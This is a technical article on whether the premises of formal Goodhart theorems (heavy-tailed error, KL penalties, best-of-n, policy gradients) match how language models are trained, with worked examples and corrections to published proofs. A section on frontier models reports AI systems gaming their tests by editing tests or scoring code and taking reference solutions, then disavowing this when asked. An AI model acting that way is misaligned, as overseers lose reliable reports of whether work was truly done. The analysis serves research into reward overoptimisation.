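# Do the assumptions of formal Goodhart theorems hold when neural networks are trained?

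## What does a Goodhart theorem claim, and what does training on a proxy involve?

Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to a paper on monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote for the bank's July 1975 conference in Sydney. In it, he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities.

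Goodhart made his observation without proof. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have proved similar claims as theorems. They consider two quantities, one that somebody wants and one that somebody optimises. They assume conditions on both quantities and on how the optimising is done, then prove that the wanted quantity stops improving or gets worse. Such a theorem applies to a neural network only if its conditions hold when engineers train the network.

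The law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so whoever selects the highest measurements also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where measure and goal no longer stand in the relation that people observed before, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.
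- Causal: somebody acts on the measure, and the action breaks its link with the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), imagine that informative answers tend to be both long and good. Padding an answer then makes it longer and no better.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the measure. The stock case, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

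The theorems sit closest to the regressional and extremal cases, since those need nothing beyond a measure, a goal and selection pressure.

### True reward, proxy reward and error

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the law with a student and an exam. The true reward, which the designer wants to be high, is how well the student understands the subject. The proxy reward, which people optimise instead, is the exam mark. The error is the proxy reward minus the true reward.

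Suppose the student's understanding (the true reward) and mark (the proxy reward) both start at 50 out of 100. A month of study raises understanding to 70 and the mark to 72, an error of 2. The student then drills past papers, which raises the mark to 85 but leaves understanding at 70. The error has grown to 15 and some effort has been wasted, but understanding has not fallen, so the error can be large even if the true reward never falls. Finally, the student stops studying, works out how to cheat, and scores 95 while understanding drops to 60. Only this last stage is overoptimisation, because the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

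Notation and the sign of the error vary between papers. In the theorems on heavy-tailed error, V is the true reward and U is the proxy, but in the theorem on missing attributes, U is the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues call the true reward R0. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the error as true reward minus proxy, rather than proxy minus true.

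Machine learning optimises a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A policy's reward is an average over the outputs it produces, so an output that appears once in a thousand times can dominate the policy's proxy reward if its score is large enough.

### Training a language model on a proxy

Training starts from a base policy, a language model that engineers have already trained to predict text and usually also to imitate example answers. They then need an automatic way to score a great many answers, because human judges would be too expensive.

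In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network that engineers fit to human choices. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. For each prompt, the engineers sample two answers from the starting model, and an annotator picks the better one. The engineers then fit the reward model r on the assumption that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Under this assumption, people prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The comparisons cover only the kinds of answers that the starting model gives, so the score for any other kind is an extrapolation.

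Wang and colleagues describe two alternatives to annotators. One is an AI judge, whose biases carry over to the proxy. The other is an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests for a program or a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem. Flattery is less likely to raise a checker's score, but that score is still a proxy, because a model that guesses the right answer gets full marks.

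The optimisation itself is a short loop. The engineers' software samples several answers to a prompt from the current policy, scores each with the proxy, and subtracts the group's average. It then adjusts the network's parameters so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. This is the policy gradient, and in the version that *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, the update for a prompt s with N sampled answers a_i is proportional to

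(1/N) Σ (R(s, a_i) − b) ∇ log π(a_i | s),

where R is the proxy reward, π the policy and b the average score of the N answers. If four answers score 2, 3, 3 and 8, the average is 4 and their weights are −2, −1, −1 and +4. The next round samples from the policy as it now stands. An answer that never turns up in a sample has no term in the sum, however high the proxy would have scored it.

Most RLHF recipes add a brake. Instead of the proxy reward alone, training maximises

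E[proxy reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where π0 is the base policy and KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)), summed over outputs y, is the KL divergence. This is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy shifts weight onto outputs that the old one found unlikely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain the idea, the penalty should keep the policy among outputs where the reward model's errors are still small. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL term as the most popular form of regularisation as of 2026. It is not universal, though: *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those who sometimes leave it out. A theorem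 about the penalised objective does not describe those runs.

Training on a proxy also involves deciding when to stop. The RLHF Book's course notes *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* describe a recurring pattern in RLHF runs, in which the training reward keeps rising while separate evaluations of the model peak and then decline. An engineer who watches those evaluations can keep the version from around the peak, but the evaluations are also a proxy, and the true reward remains unobserved.

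### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling optimises against a proxy without any training, so the model's parameters don't change. One samples n outputs from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends the method for studying proxy optimisation, partly because its mathematics is tractable, and reports that even best-of-4 gave answers that people clearly preferred.

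The KL divergence from the base policy measures how much optimisation either method has done on the same scale. If the base policy's outputs are ranked by proxy reward from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with no ties, their ranks are uniformly distributed. The best of n samples then has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-4 is about 0.64 nats from the base policy, while reaching 10 nats would require sampling roughly 60,000 answers for each one kept.

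Best-of-n and policy-gradient training are not equivalent, even at equal distances. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the margin by which an output wins has no effect, whereas the policy-gradient update depends on the size of the score. Best-of-n can also make an output at most n times as likely as it was, because the output must first appear among the n draws. Training has no such limit, because each round builds on the policy from the last, so an output's probability can double repeatedly. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward follows a different functional form under each method as optimisation proceeds, so a theorem that fits one method may not fit the other.

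### What a theorem assumes

The premises of a Goodhart theorem can concern the rewards, the set of possible outcomes or the optimiser.

Premises about the rewards describe how the proxy relates to the true reward. A theorem may assume that the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than every exponential. It may also assume that the error is independent of the true reward, or that the proxy omits attributes people value, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a simple model, measure = goal + discrepancy, and shows that the distribution of the discrepancy alone determines whether a very weak or a strong form of the law holds.

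Some premises specify the set of outcomes the optimiser can choose from. Some of the results of Kwa and colleagues need a true reward with no upper bound. Karwowski and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and allow any policy. Each policy then has an occupancy measure, a vector of the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state, and together these vectors fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Read literally, premises about outcomes can fail for language models. A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so any reward on them is bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over its actual range.

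Assumptions about the optimiser specify how it makes its choice. In some theorems it finds the exact maximum of the penalised objective. In others it discards every output that scores below a threshold, in the limit as the threshold goes to infinity, or it climbs the polytope by steepest ascent. Engineers who train language models do none of these. Discarding outputs below a threshold is more like best-of-n than like a policy gradient, and it is far from obvious what a network trained on samples has in common with steepest ascent over a polytope.

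Researchers can test a premise about the tail of the error by scoring many outputs, without a training run, but they have to examine training itself to test a premise about the optimiser.

### What a theorem concludes

Goodhart theorems also differ widely in what they prove, and much confusion comes from mistaking a weak conclusion for a strong one. Four kinds of conclusion are worth distinguishing.

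- A bad policy exists. Somewhere among all possible policies there is one with a very high proxy reward and a true reward no better than the base policy's. The best-known result of Kwa and colleagues, on heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty, has this form. They call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart.
- The optimal policy is bad. Whatever maximises the stated objective does poorly on the true reward. The verdict can also be cheerful: for light-tailed, independent error, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy does well once the penalty is weak enough.
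- The limit is bad. As optimisation grows without end, the true reward sinks back to where it started, or lower.
- A training run will pass through a decline. This is a claim about the path, and it is the one that matters most to somebody watching a run. The polytope account of Karwowski and colleagues aims at it.

A bad limit does imply some decline, because a true reward that rises at first and ends up where it began must fall somewhere in between. But the theorem does not necessarily show where, and the fall may come only after more optimisation than anyone will ever do. An imperfect proxy also does not always lead to a decline. Karwowski and colleagues tested a wide range of small simulated environments with mismatched rewards, using an exact planning method instead of gradient training, and found a drop in true reward in 19.3% of the experiments.

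The widest gap is between the existence of a bad policy and a decline in true reward during training, as a toy case shows. Suppose a base policy gives ordinary answers whose true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores all of them correctly. The only exception is a string of gibberish with a true reward of 0 and a proxy score of one million, which the base policy produces with probability one in a trillion.

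A policy could output the gibberish once in a thousand times and otherwise behave like the base policy. Its average proxy reward would be about 1,000, and its true reward would be slightly below the base policy's 0.5. Its KL divergence from the base policy would be about 0.001 × log(10^9), less a small correction, or 0.02 nats. That is about a thirtieth of the KL divergence of best-of-4, which would have raised the true reward to 0.8. So a policy can have a very high proxy reward, with no gain in true reward, and still be so close to the base policy that no ordinary KL penalty would rule it out.

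A training run that samples a million answers in total has about a one in a million chance of ever producing the gibberish, as long as the gibberish stays about as rare as it was at the start. If it never appears, every update comes from answers that the proxy scores correctly, and nothing pushes the true reward down. With a trillion samples, the gibberish would probably appear at least once, and a single appearance could wreck the policy, because its score of a million would outweigh everything else in the update.

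In real networks, unlike in the toy case, all outputs share parameters. An update on ordinary answers therefore also shifts the probability of strings that nobody has sampled, and it might make the gibberish more likely or even rarer. No existence proof can settle which. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own result, noting that their bad policies are one family among many that score well and that where a run ends up "depends on RL training dynamics".

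## What have experiments on proxy training shown?

To find out how a training run affects the true reward, researchers have to measure it as the proxy reward rises. Using human judges for this is expensive, because researchers need new judgements at many points in many runs, and detecting the small differences between neighbouring points takes many judgements. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments that use a large reward model in place of human judges.

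### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for later experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward, had 6 billion parameters and was built for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels.

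In most experiments the policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimised it against each proxy using best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. They left out the KL penalty except when studying its effect. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

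Gao and colleagues write the gain in gold score, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and β sets how strongly the proxy's flaws then lower it.

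By calculus, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the base level at e times that d, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 samples per answer, and lose all its gains at 16 nats. Reaching 16 nats would take about 24 million samples per answer, which is too many for the full collapse to be seen in practice.

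Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula up to 10 nats, but little evidence about the limit of endless optimisation, where both formulas fall to minus infinity. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

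Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, with only β shrinking as the proxy grew, so the peak was further out and higher for larger proxies. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with. If more capable policies exploited a proxy's flaws sooner, the larger one should have peaked earlier. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

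### What the curves say about KL divergence and noise

Several theorems concern the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found worked like early stopping. It made the gold score settle sooner, but at any given KL divergence the score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

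They also compared their curves with the regressional case, in which the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, selecting answers with a proxy score x points above average yields an expected true reward that is

x · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points above average. With equal variances, half of every extra proxy point is real. The other half is luck, but the true reward never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for noise confined to a narrow range. Since their gold scores did fall, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The noise might have heavier tails, or it might depend on the true reward. Their own explanation is the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation pushes the policy towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

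If that explanation is right, collecting fresh comparisons during training should help, because the proxy is then trained on the answers the policy currently gives. Gao and colleagues extrapolated the benefit from their formula but did not test it experimentally. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage and the same α and β throughout, the final gold score is higher by βd log k than with a single proxy. At the distance where the gold score would peak with a single proxy, four stages would give about 2.4 times the single-proxy gain.

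The rise and fall seen with PPO also occurs with direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues measured quality by GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better, instead of a gold score. They found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer-length bias, a well-known flaw of preference data, did not remove the overoptimisation.

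All these curves are limited by their gold standard, which is itself a model. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may have errors in common. If the proxy and the gold model share an error, it doesn't show up as a decline, even if people would notice one. Using a gold model also leaves out the errors human annotators make when they sometimes prefer answers that only look right.

### How much more data helps

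Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget in nats, they argue that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}.

They derive this from a toy model in which the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers suitable. The base policy chooses among these without any information about reward. The optimiser sees M comparisons and may move the policy at most K nats. Its gain is then at most

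σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The σ√(2K) term in the minimum arises because moving K nats is about as useful as choosing the best of e^K random answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the optimiser can't do better than the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this upper bound.

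The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by repeating the gold-model experiment at a larger scale. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats.

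For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise to the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than their formula did. The evidence for the square root comes from the larger proxies, where statistical tests on noise-free labels favoured it. The experiments therefore firmly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but support the exact formula less firmly. They also test only the effect of data, because each point is a peak over all values of n.

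The theory limits the gain but does not predict a decline. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof gives each answer its expected true reward, given the comparisons. In the toy model, such a proxy is right on average whatever policy the optimiser picks, so optimising harder against it never lowers the expected true reward. The gain stops growing once the optimiser has used all the information in the comparisons. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from something the toy model leaves out. One possible cause is that neural reward models sometimes give high scores to answers unlike anything in their training data, whereas an ideal estimator would give those answers an average score.

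Aouad and colleagues also did no gradient training of the policy. They used best-of-n and a method they call tilting, which reweights the 8,192 existing answers so that an answer's weight grows exponentially with its proxy score. Tilting approximates the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, so it suits theorems about that optimum. But both methods can only shift weight among answers that the base policy has already produced, a limit that a policy gradient doesn't have. They suggest policy training as future work.

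### What shapes can the curve take?

The true reward doesn't always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks every output correctly, so best-of-n can't make the true reward decline.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study methods that sample answers and select among them by proxy score. They list four shapes for the curve that shows how true answer quality changes as selection gets stronger. In best-of-n, selection moves towards the proxy's top-ranked answers as n grows, so the shape depends on the average quality of answers at each proxy rank.

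- Steady improvement: the true reward keeps rising. This happens if higher-ranked answers are better all the way up.
- Reward hacking: the true reward rises, then falls. Higher-ranked answers are better up to a point, but the very top ranks contain bad answers with inflated scores.
- Reward "grokking": the true reward falls, then rises. The middle ranks are poor, but the top ranks are good.
- Immediate decline: the true reward falls from the start, because higher-ranked answers are worse throughout.

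Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to show that the list is complete. It requires that increasing the selection parameter shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in a regular way, as it does in best-of-n. They conclude that the true reward then either moves in only one direction or reverses direction exactly once. Their claim that this holds for any bounded, non-negative true reward is too strong.

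Suppose answers have a true reward of 1 if they rank between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

(0.9^n − 0.5^n) + (1 − 0.999^n).

This is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. The curve changes direction twice, rising, falling and rising again. For best-of-n, though, the curve changes direction no more often than the true reward does as one moves up the ranking. The four shapes are a complete list if the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. That is plausible for many proxies, but it needs to be checked.

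The gap matters in practice for HedgeTune, an algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding the value of n at which the true reward stops rising. It needs a sample of true rewards, for instance from a more expensive judge. A peak that it finds is guaranteed to be the best n only if the true reward curve turns just once, since otherwise a later peak might be higher.

Their experiments show that even a small flaw in a proxy can matter. In one, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relation. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, a softer form of selection beat best-of-n by 10% from about n = 50. They also trained small proxies of 44 million parameters on labels from a gold model. In runs where hacking appeared, either choosing n well or softening the selection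 kept the true reward at its peak.

### A run with gradient training

Best-of-n curves are easy to produce, because one pool of scored answers gives the results for every value of n. Curves for gradient training require logging both the proxy and the true reward during a run. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did this in *Better Call Reward*, training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately chose a bad proxy. It was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. The true reward, which they logged but did not train on, was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the model gave no answer in the required format.

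The training run lasted 476 updates. It used the group-average form of the policy gradient, dividing by the spread of scores within each group, and a small KL penalty. The proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward stayed close to zero throughout and averaged 0.03 over the second half.

Accuracy on 320 separate questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, even though Sahoo and Shenk's true reward stayed nearly flat. Their true reward subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts missing answers as zero. Before training, the model got 50% of these questions right, got 40% wrong and left 10% unanswered, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it got about 7% right, got 4% wrong and left 89% unanswered, for an average of about 0.03. The drop in wrong answers offset most of the drop in right ones. The same run would look like a collapse under a measure that counted unanswered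 questions as failures.

The cause seems to have been the length of the model's answers, which grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. The limit was 256, and the instructions told the model to put its yes or no at the end, so many answers were probably cut off before they reached it. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid answering, and suggest running the trained model again with a higher limit. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but that is based on only about 35 answers.

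The decline started almost at once. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50.0% after 15 updates, 44.0% after 30 and 33.3% after 45. There was no initial improvement like the one Gao and colleagues found, and there was no reason to expect one, because this proxy contains no information about correctness, whereas a reward model trained on preferences does, at least for ordinary answers.

This was a single run with one random seed and a proxy that nobody would seriously use, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to other settings. But it shows that ordinary gradient training can find and exploit a flaw within a few hundred updates, even with a KL penalty. The flaw was easy to find because a slightly longer answer always scored slightly better, up to a cap that the token limit kept answers from reaching. In the earlier toy case, the gibberish is rare, and the score doesn't rise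 gradually as answers get closer to it.

### Frontier models that game their tests

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), from METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, describes much less artificial cases, involving models from several developers on software and AI research tasks. Some of the models changed the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of an existing solution that the scorer used for checking. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so the behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task.

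*The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026*, an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a reward hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with an added request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. It also describes a case that OpenAI published in April 2026. A reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained on it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those outputs to train further models, which also learned to mention the creatures.

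These reports are strong evidence that reward hacking happens outside the laboratory set-ups described above. They are less useful for judging a theorem, because that requires measuring the proxy reward and the true reward at several points in the same optimisation process. METR tested finished models, each of which provides only one point. The models also gamed METR's own score, which was not the reward their developers had used in training. A hacking rate of 80% is compatible with a true reward that rose for most of training and then dipped, one that rose throughout while hacking spread alongside real skill, or one that fell from the start. The goblin case does involve a known error in a training reward, but MIRI's account doesn't measure how much worse the answers became.

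The table below lists the studies that did measure true reward, or a stand-in for it, under increasing optimisation or with increasing data.

| Study | Optimiser | How true reward was measured | Shape found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-n | Gold reward model, 6 billion parameters | Rise, then fall: d(α − βd) |
| Gao and colleagues | Policy gradient (PPO), mostly without a KL penalty | Same gold model | Rise, then slower fall: d(α − β log d) |
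| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Gradient training directly on preferences | Win rates judged by GPT-4 | Rise, then fall; same formula as for PPO |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Best-of-n and softer variants | Constructed true reward; gold reward model | Rise, then fall where hacking appeared; four shapes in theory |
| Aouad and colleagues | Best-of-n and tilting; no policy training | Gold reward model, 70 billion parameters | Peak gain grows roughly as √(log M) |
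| Sahoo and Shenk | Policy gradient with a small KL penalty | Correctness of the answer, 0 if missing | True reward flat near zero; accuracy falls from the start |

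## What do the theorems on heavy-tailed error prove?

If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues study what happens when the noise has a different distribution. They write U = V + X, where U is the proxy reward, V the true reward and X the error, and treat all three as random variables whose values come from sampling outputs from the base policy. Their results depend mainly on how fast the probability of extreme values falls. X is heavy-tailed if e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0. A tail of 1/x³ meets this condition, but normal and exponential tails do not.

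| Theorem | Premises | Conclusion | Kind of claim | Independence of V and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean | Some other distribution has a mean as high as you like, at a KL divergence as small as you like | Existence | Not needed |
| 2 | Scores have a light-tailed distribution | A limit on KL divergence limits the mean, and the gain shrinks to zero with the KL divergence | Covers every distribution | Not needed |
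| 3 | The base policy is a language model whose proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean | Some policy has a proxy reward as high as you like, at a KL divergence as small as you like | Existence | Not needed |
| 4 | V and X are light-tailed, and V has no upper bound | The true reward of the optimal policy goes to infinity as the KL penalty weakens | Optimal policy | Needed, but missing from the formal statement |
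| 5 | X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and V has a much lighter tail | Among outputs with U above a threshold, average V returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises | Limit | Needed |
| 6 | The tail of X is thinner than every exponential, and V has no upper bound | Among outputs with U above a threshold, average V goes to infinity | Limit | Needed |

### A large reward for almost no KL divergence

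The proof of Theorem 1 constructs the new distribution explicitly. It first shifts all scores so that their mean under the base distribution is zero. For a desired gain c and a high threshold t, it then multiplies the probability of every score above t by c/(t q(t)), where q(t) is the base distribution's probability of a score above t. This gives the scores above t a total probability of c/t, and the proof scales down the other probabilities to compensate.

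This moves a probability of c/t − q(t) from scores that average less than zero to scores above t. The mean therefore rises by more than

(c/t − q(t)) · t = c − t·q(t).

Because the base distribution has a finite mean, t·q(t) goes to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least c in the limit.

The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

(1 − c/t) · log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − q(t))] + (c/t) · log[(c/t)/q(t)].

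The first term goes to zero. Once t is larger than c, the second is at most (c/t) · log(1/q(t)). In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q(t)) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, however small, so the second term also goes to zero. This is the only step that uses the heavy tail. With an exponential tail, q(t) = e^(−t), the second term would approach c nats. With a normal tail, log(1/q(t)) is about t²/2, so the second term would grow with t.

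Suppose, for example, that the score X satisfies P(X > x) = x^(−3) for x above 1. The mean is 1.5, and scores above t average 1.5t. The base policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. Raising that probability to 1% adds 0.01 × 1,500, or about 15, to the mean. The table compares this gain with those from more extreme versions of the same change, and with the largest gain a normal distribution with variance 1 allows at the same KL divergence.

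| Threshold | Probability placed above it | Gain in mean | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain for a unit normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 | 0.024 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | about 15 | 0.0000004 | 0.0009 |

The last column illustrates Theorem 2. For any s > 0 at which the average of e^(sV) under the base distribution is finite, a standard inequality gives

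new mean of V ≤ (KL + log E[e^(sV)]) / s.

If V is light-tailed, E[e^(sV)] is finite for some s > 0, so a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean of V. For a standard normal V, log E[e^(sV)] is s²/2, and the best choice of s limits the increase in the mean to √(2·KL).

Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. Kwa and colleagues use two facts about text generation: adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. They multiply the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its score. Texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions is the same for texts as for scores. They then calculate the next-token probabilities that would produce the new distribution of texts. These probabilities define a policy in the mathematical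 sense, but the proof does not establish whether any setting of a network's parameters produces it.

Theorems 2 and 3 together imply catastrophic Goodhart. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero. Theorem 2 implies that their true reward can't stay above the base policy's, but it could end up below. If the true reward had a heavy lower tail, the tiny fraction of outputs that the policy changes could be bad enough to lower the average.

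If the true reward also has a heavy upper tail, even this conclusion no longer holds. A coauthor explains in a reply under the forum version of the paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), that almost any combination of true reward and error, including an infinite true reward, is then possible at an arbitrarily low KL divergence.

### What is wrong with Theorem 4, and how to repair it

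In Theorem 4, their reassuring result, Kwa and colleagues claim that the true reward of the policy maximising E[U] − β·KL goes to infinity as β goes to zero, provided V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution. They add in their discussion that V and X must be independent, but the formal statement omits this condition.

The statement is false without the independence assumption. Let the true reward V be a standard normal variable, and let the error be X = −2V. Both are light-tailed, and the proxy reward is U = X + V = −V. Maximising this proxy drives the true reward to minus infinity.

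The printed proof also has a gap. Kwa and colleagues split the optimal policy's outputs at the median proxy reward and show that the average of V is at least the sum of two terms, one of which is half the average of V itself. In the last line they assert that this term is infinite, which is what they set out to prove.

The result is still correct under independence, and there is a short direct argument for it. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each output y the probability

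π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · e^(U(y)/β).

Since U = V + X, the weight e^(U/β) is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). If V and X are independent under the base policy, they stay independent after this reweighting, and the factor e^(X/β) does not affect the distribution of V. The true reward V therefore has the same distribution as if the engineers had optimised it directly with the same β. If V is standard normal under the base policy, its average after reweighting is 1/β. As β falls towards zero, the average of V rises towards the highest value V can take, or without limit if V has no upper bound.

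The error does reduce the gain in V, because part of the KL divergence goes on raising X, but it doesn't cause overoptimisation at any KL budget. Suppose V and X are both unit normals and the budget is 10 nats. Optimising V directly would raise V by √20, or about 4.5, whereas optimising U would raise V by √10, or about 3.2.

The argument works only if E[e^(U/β)] is finite for every β > 0, and light tails don't guarantee this. Suppose V is a standard normal and the error X has an exponential tail, P(X > x) = e^(−x). X is light-tailed, but E[e^(X/β)] is infinite when β ≤ 1, so the penalised objective has no maximum for those β. As β falls towards 1, the optimal policy's true reward rises only to 1, while its error goes to infinity. Theorem 4 therefore requires tails thinner than every exponential, such as normal tails or those of a bounded error.

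### Keeping only the outputs above a threshold

Theorems 5 and 6 model optimisation differently, as keeping only the outputs whose proxy reward is at least t. They concern what happens to the average true reward of those outputs as t grows. This model is older than the KL results. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) introduced it with the example of an AI system that writes plans for alignment research, where people keep only the plans they rate most highly.

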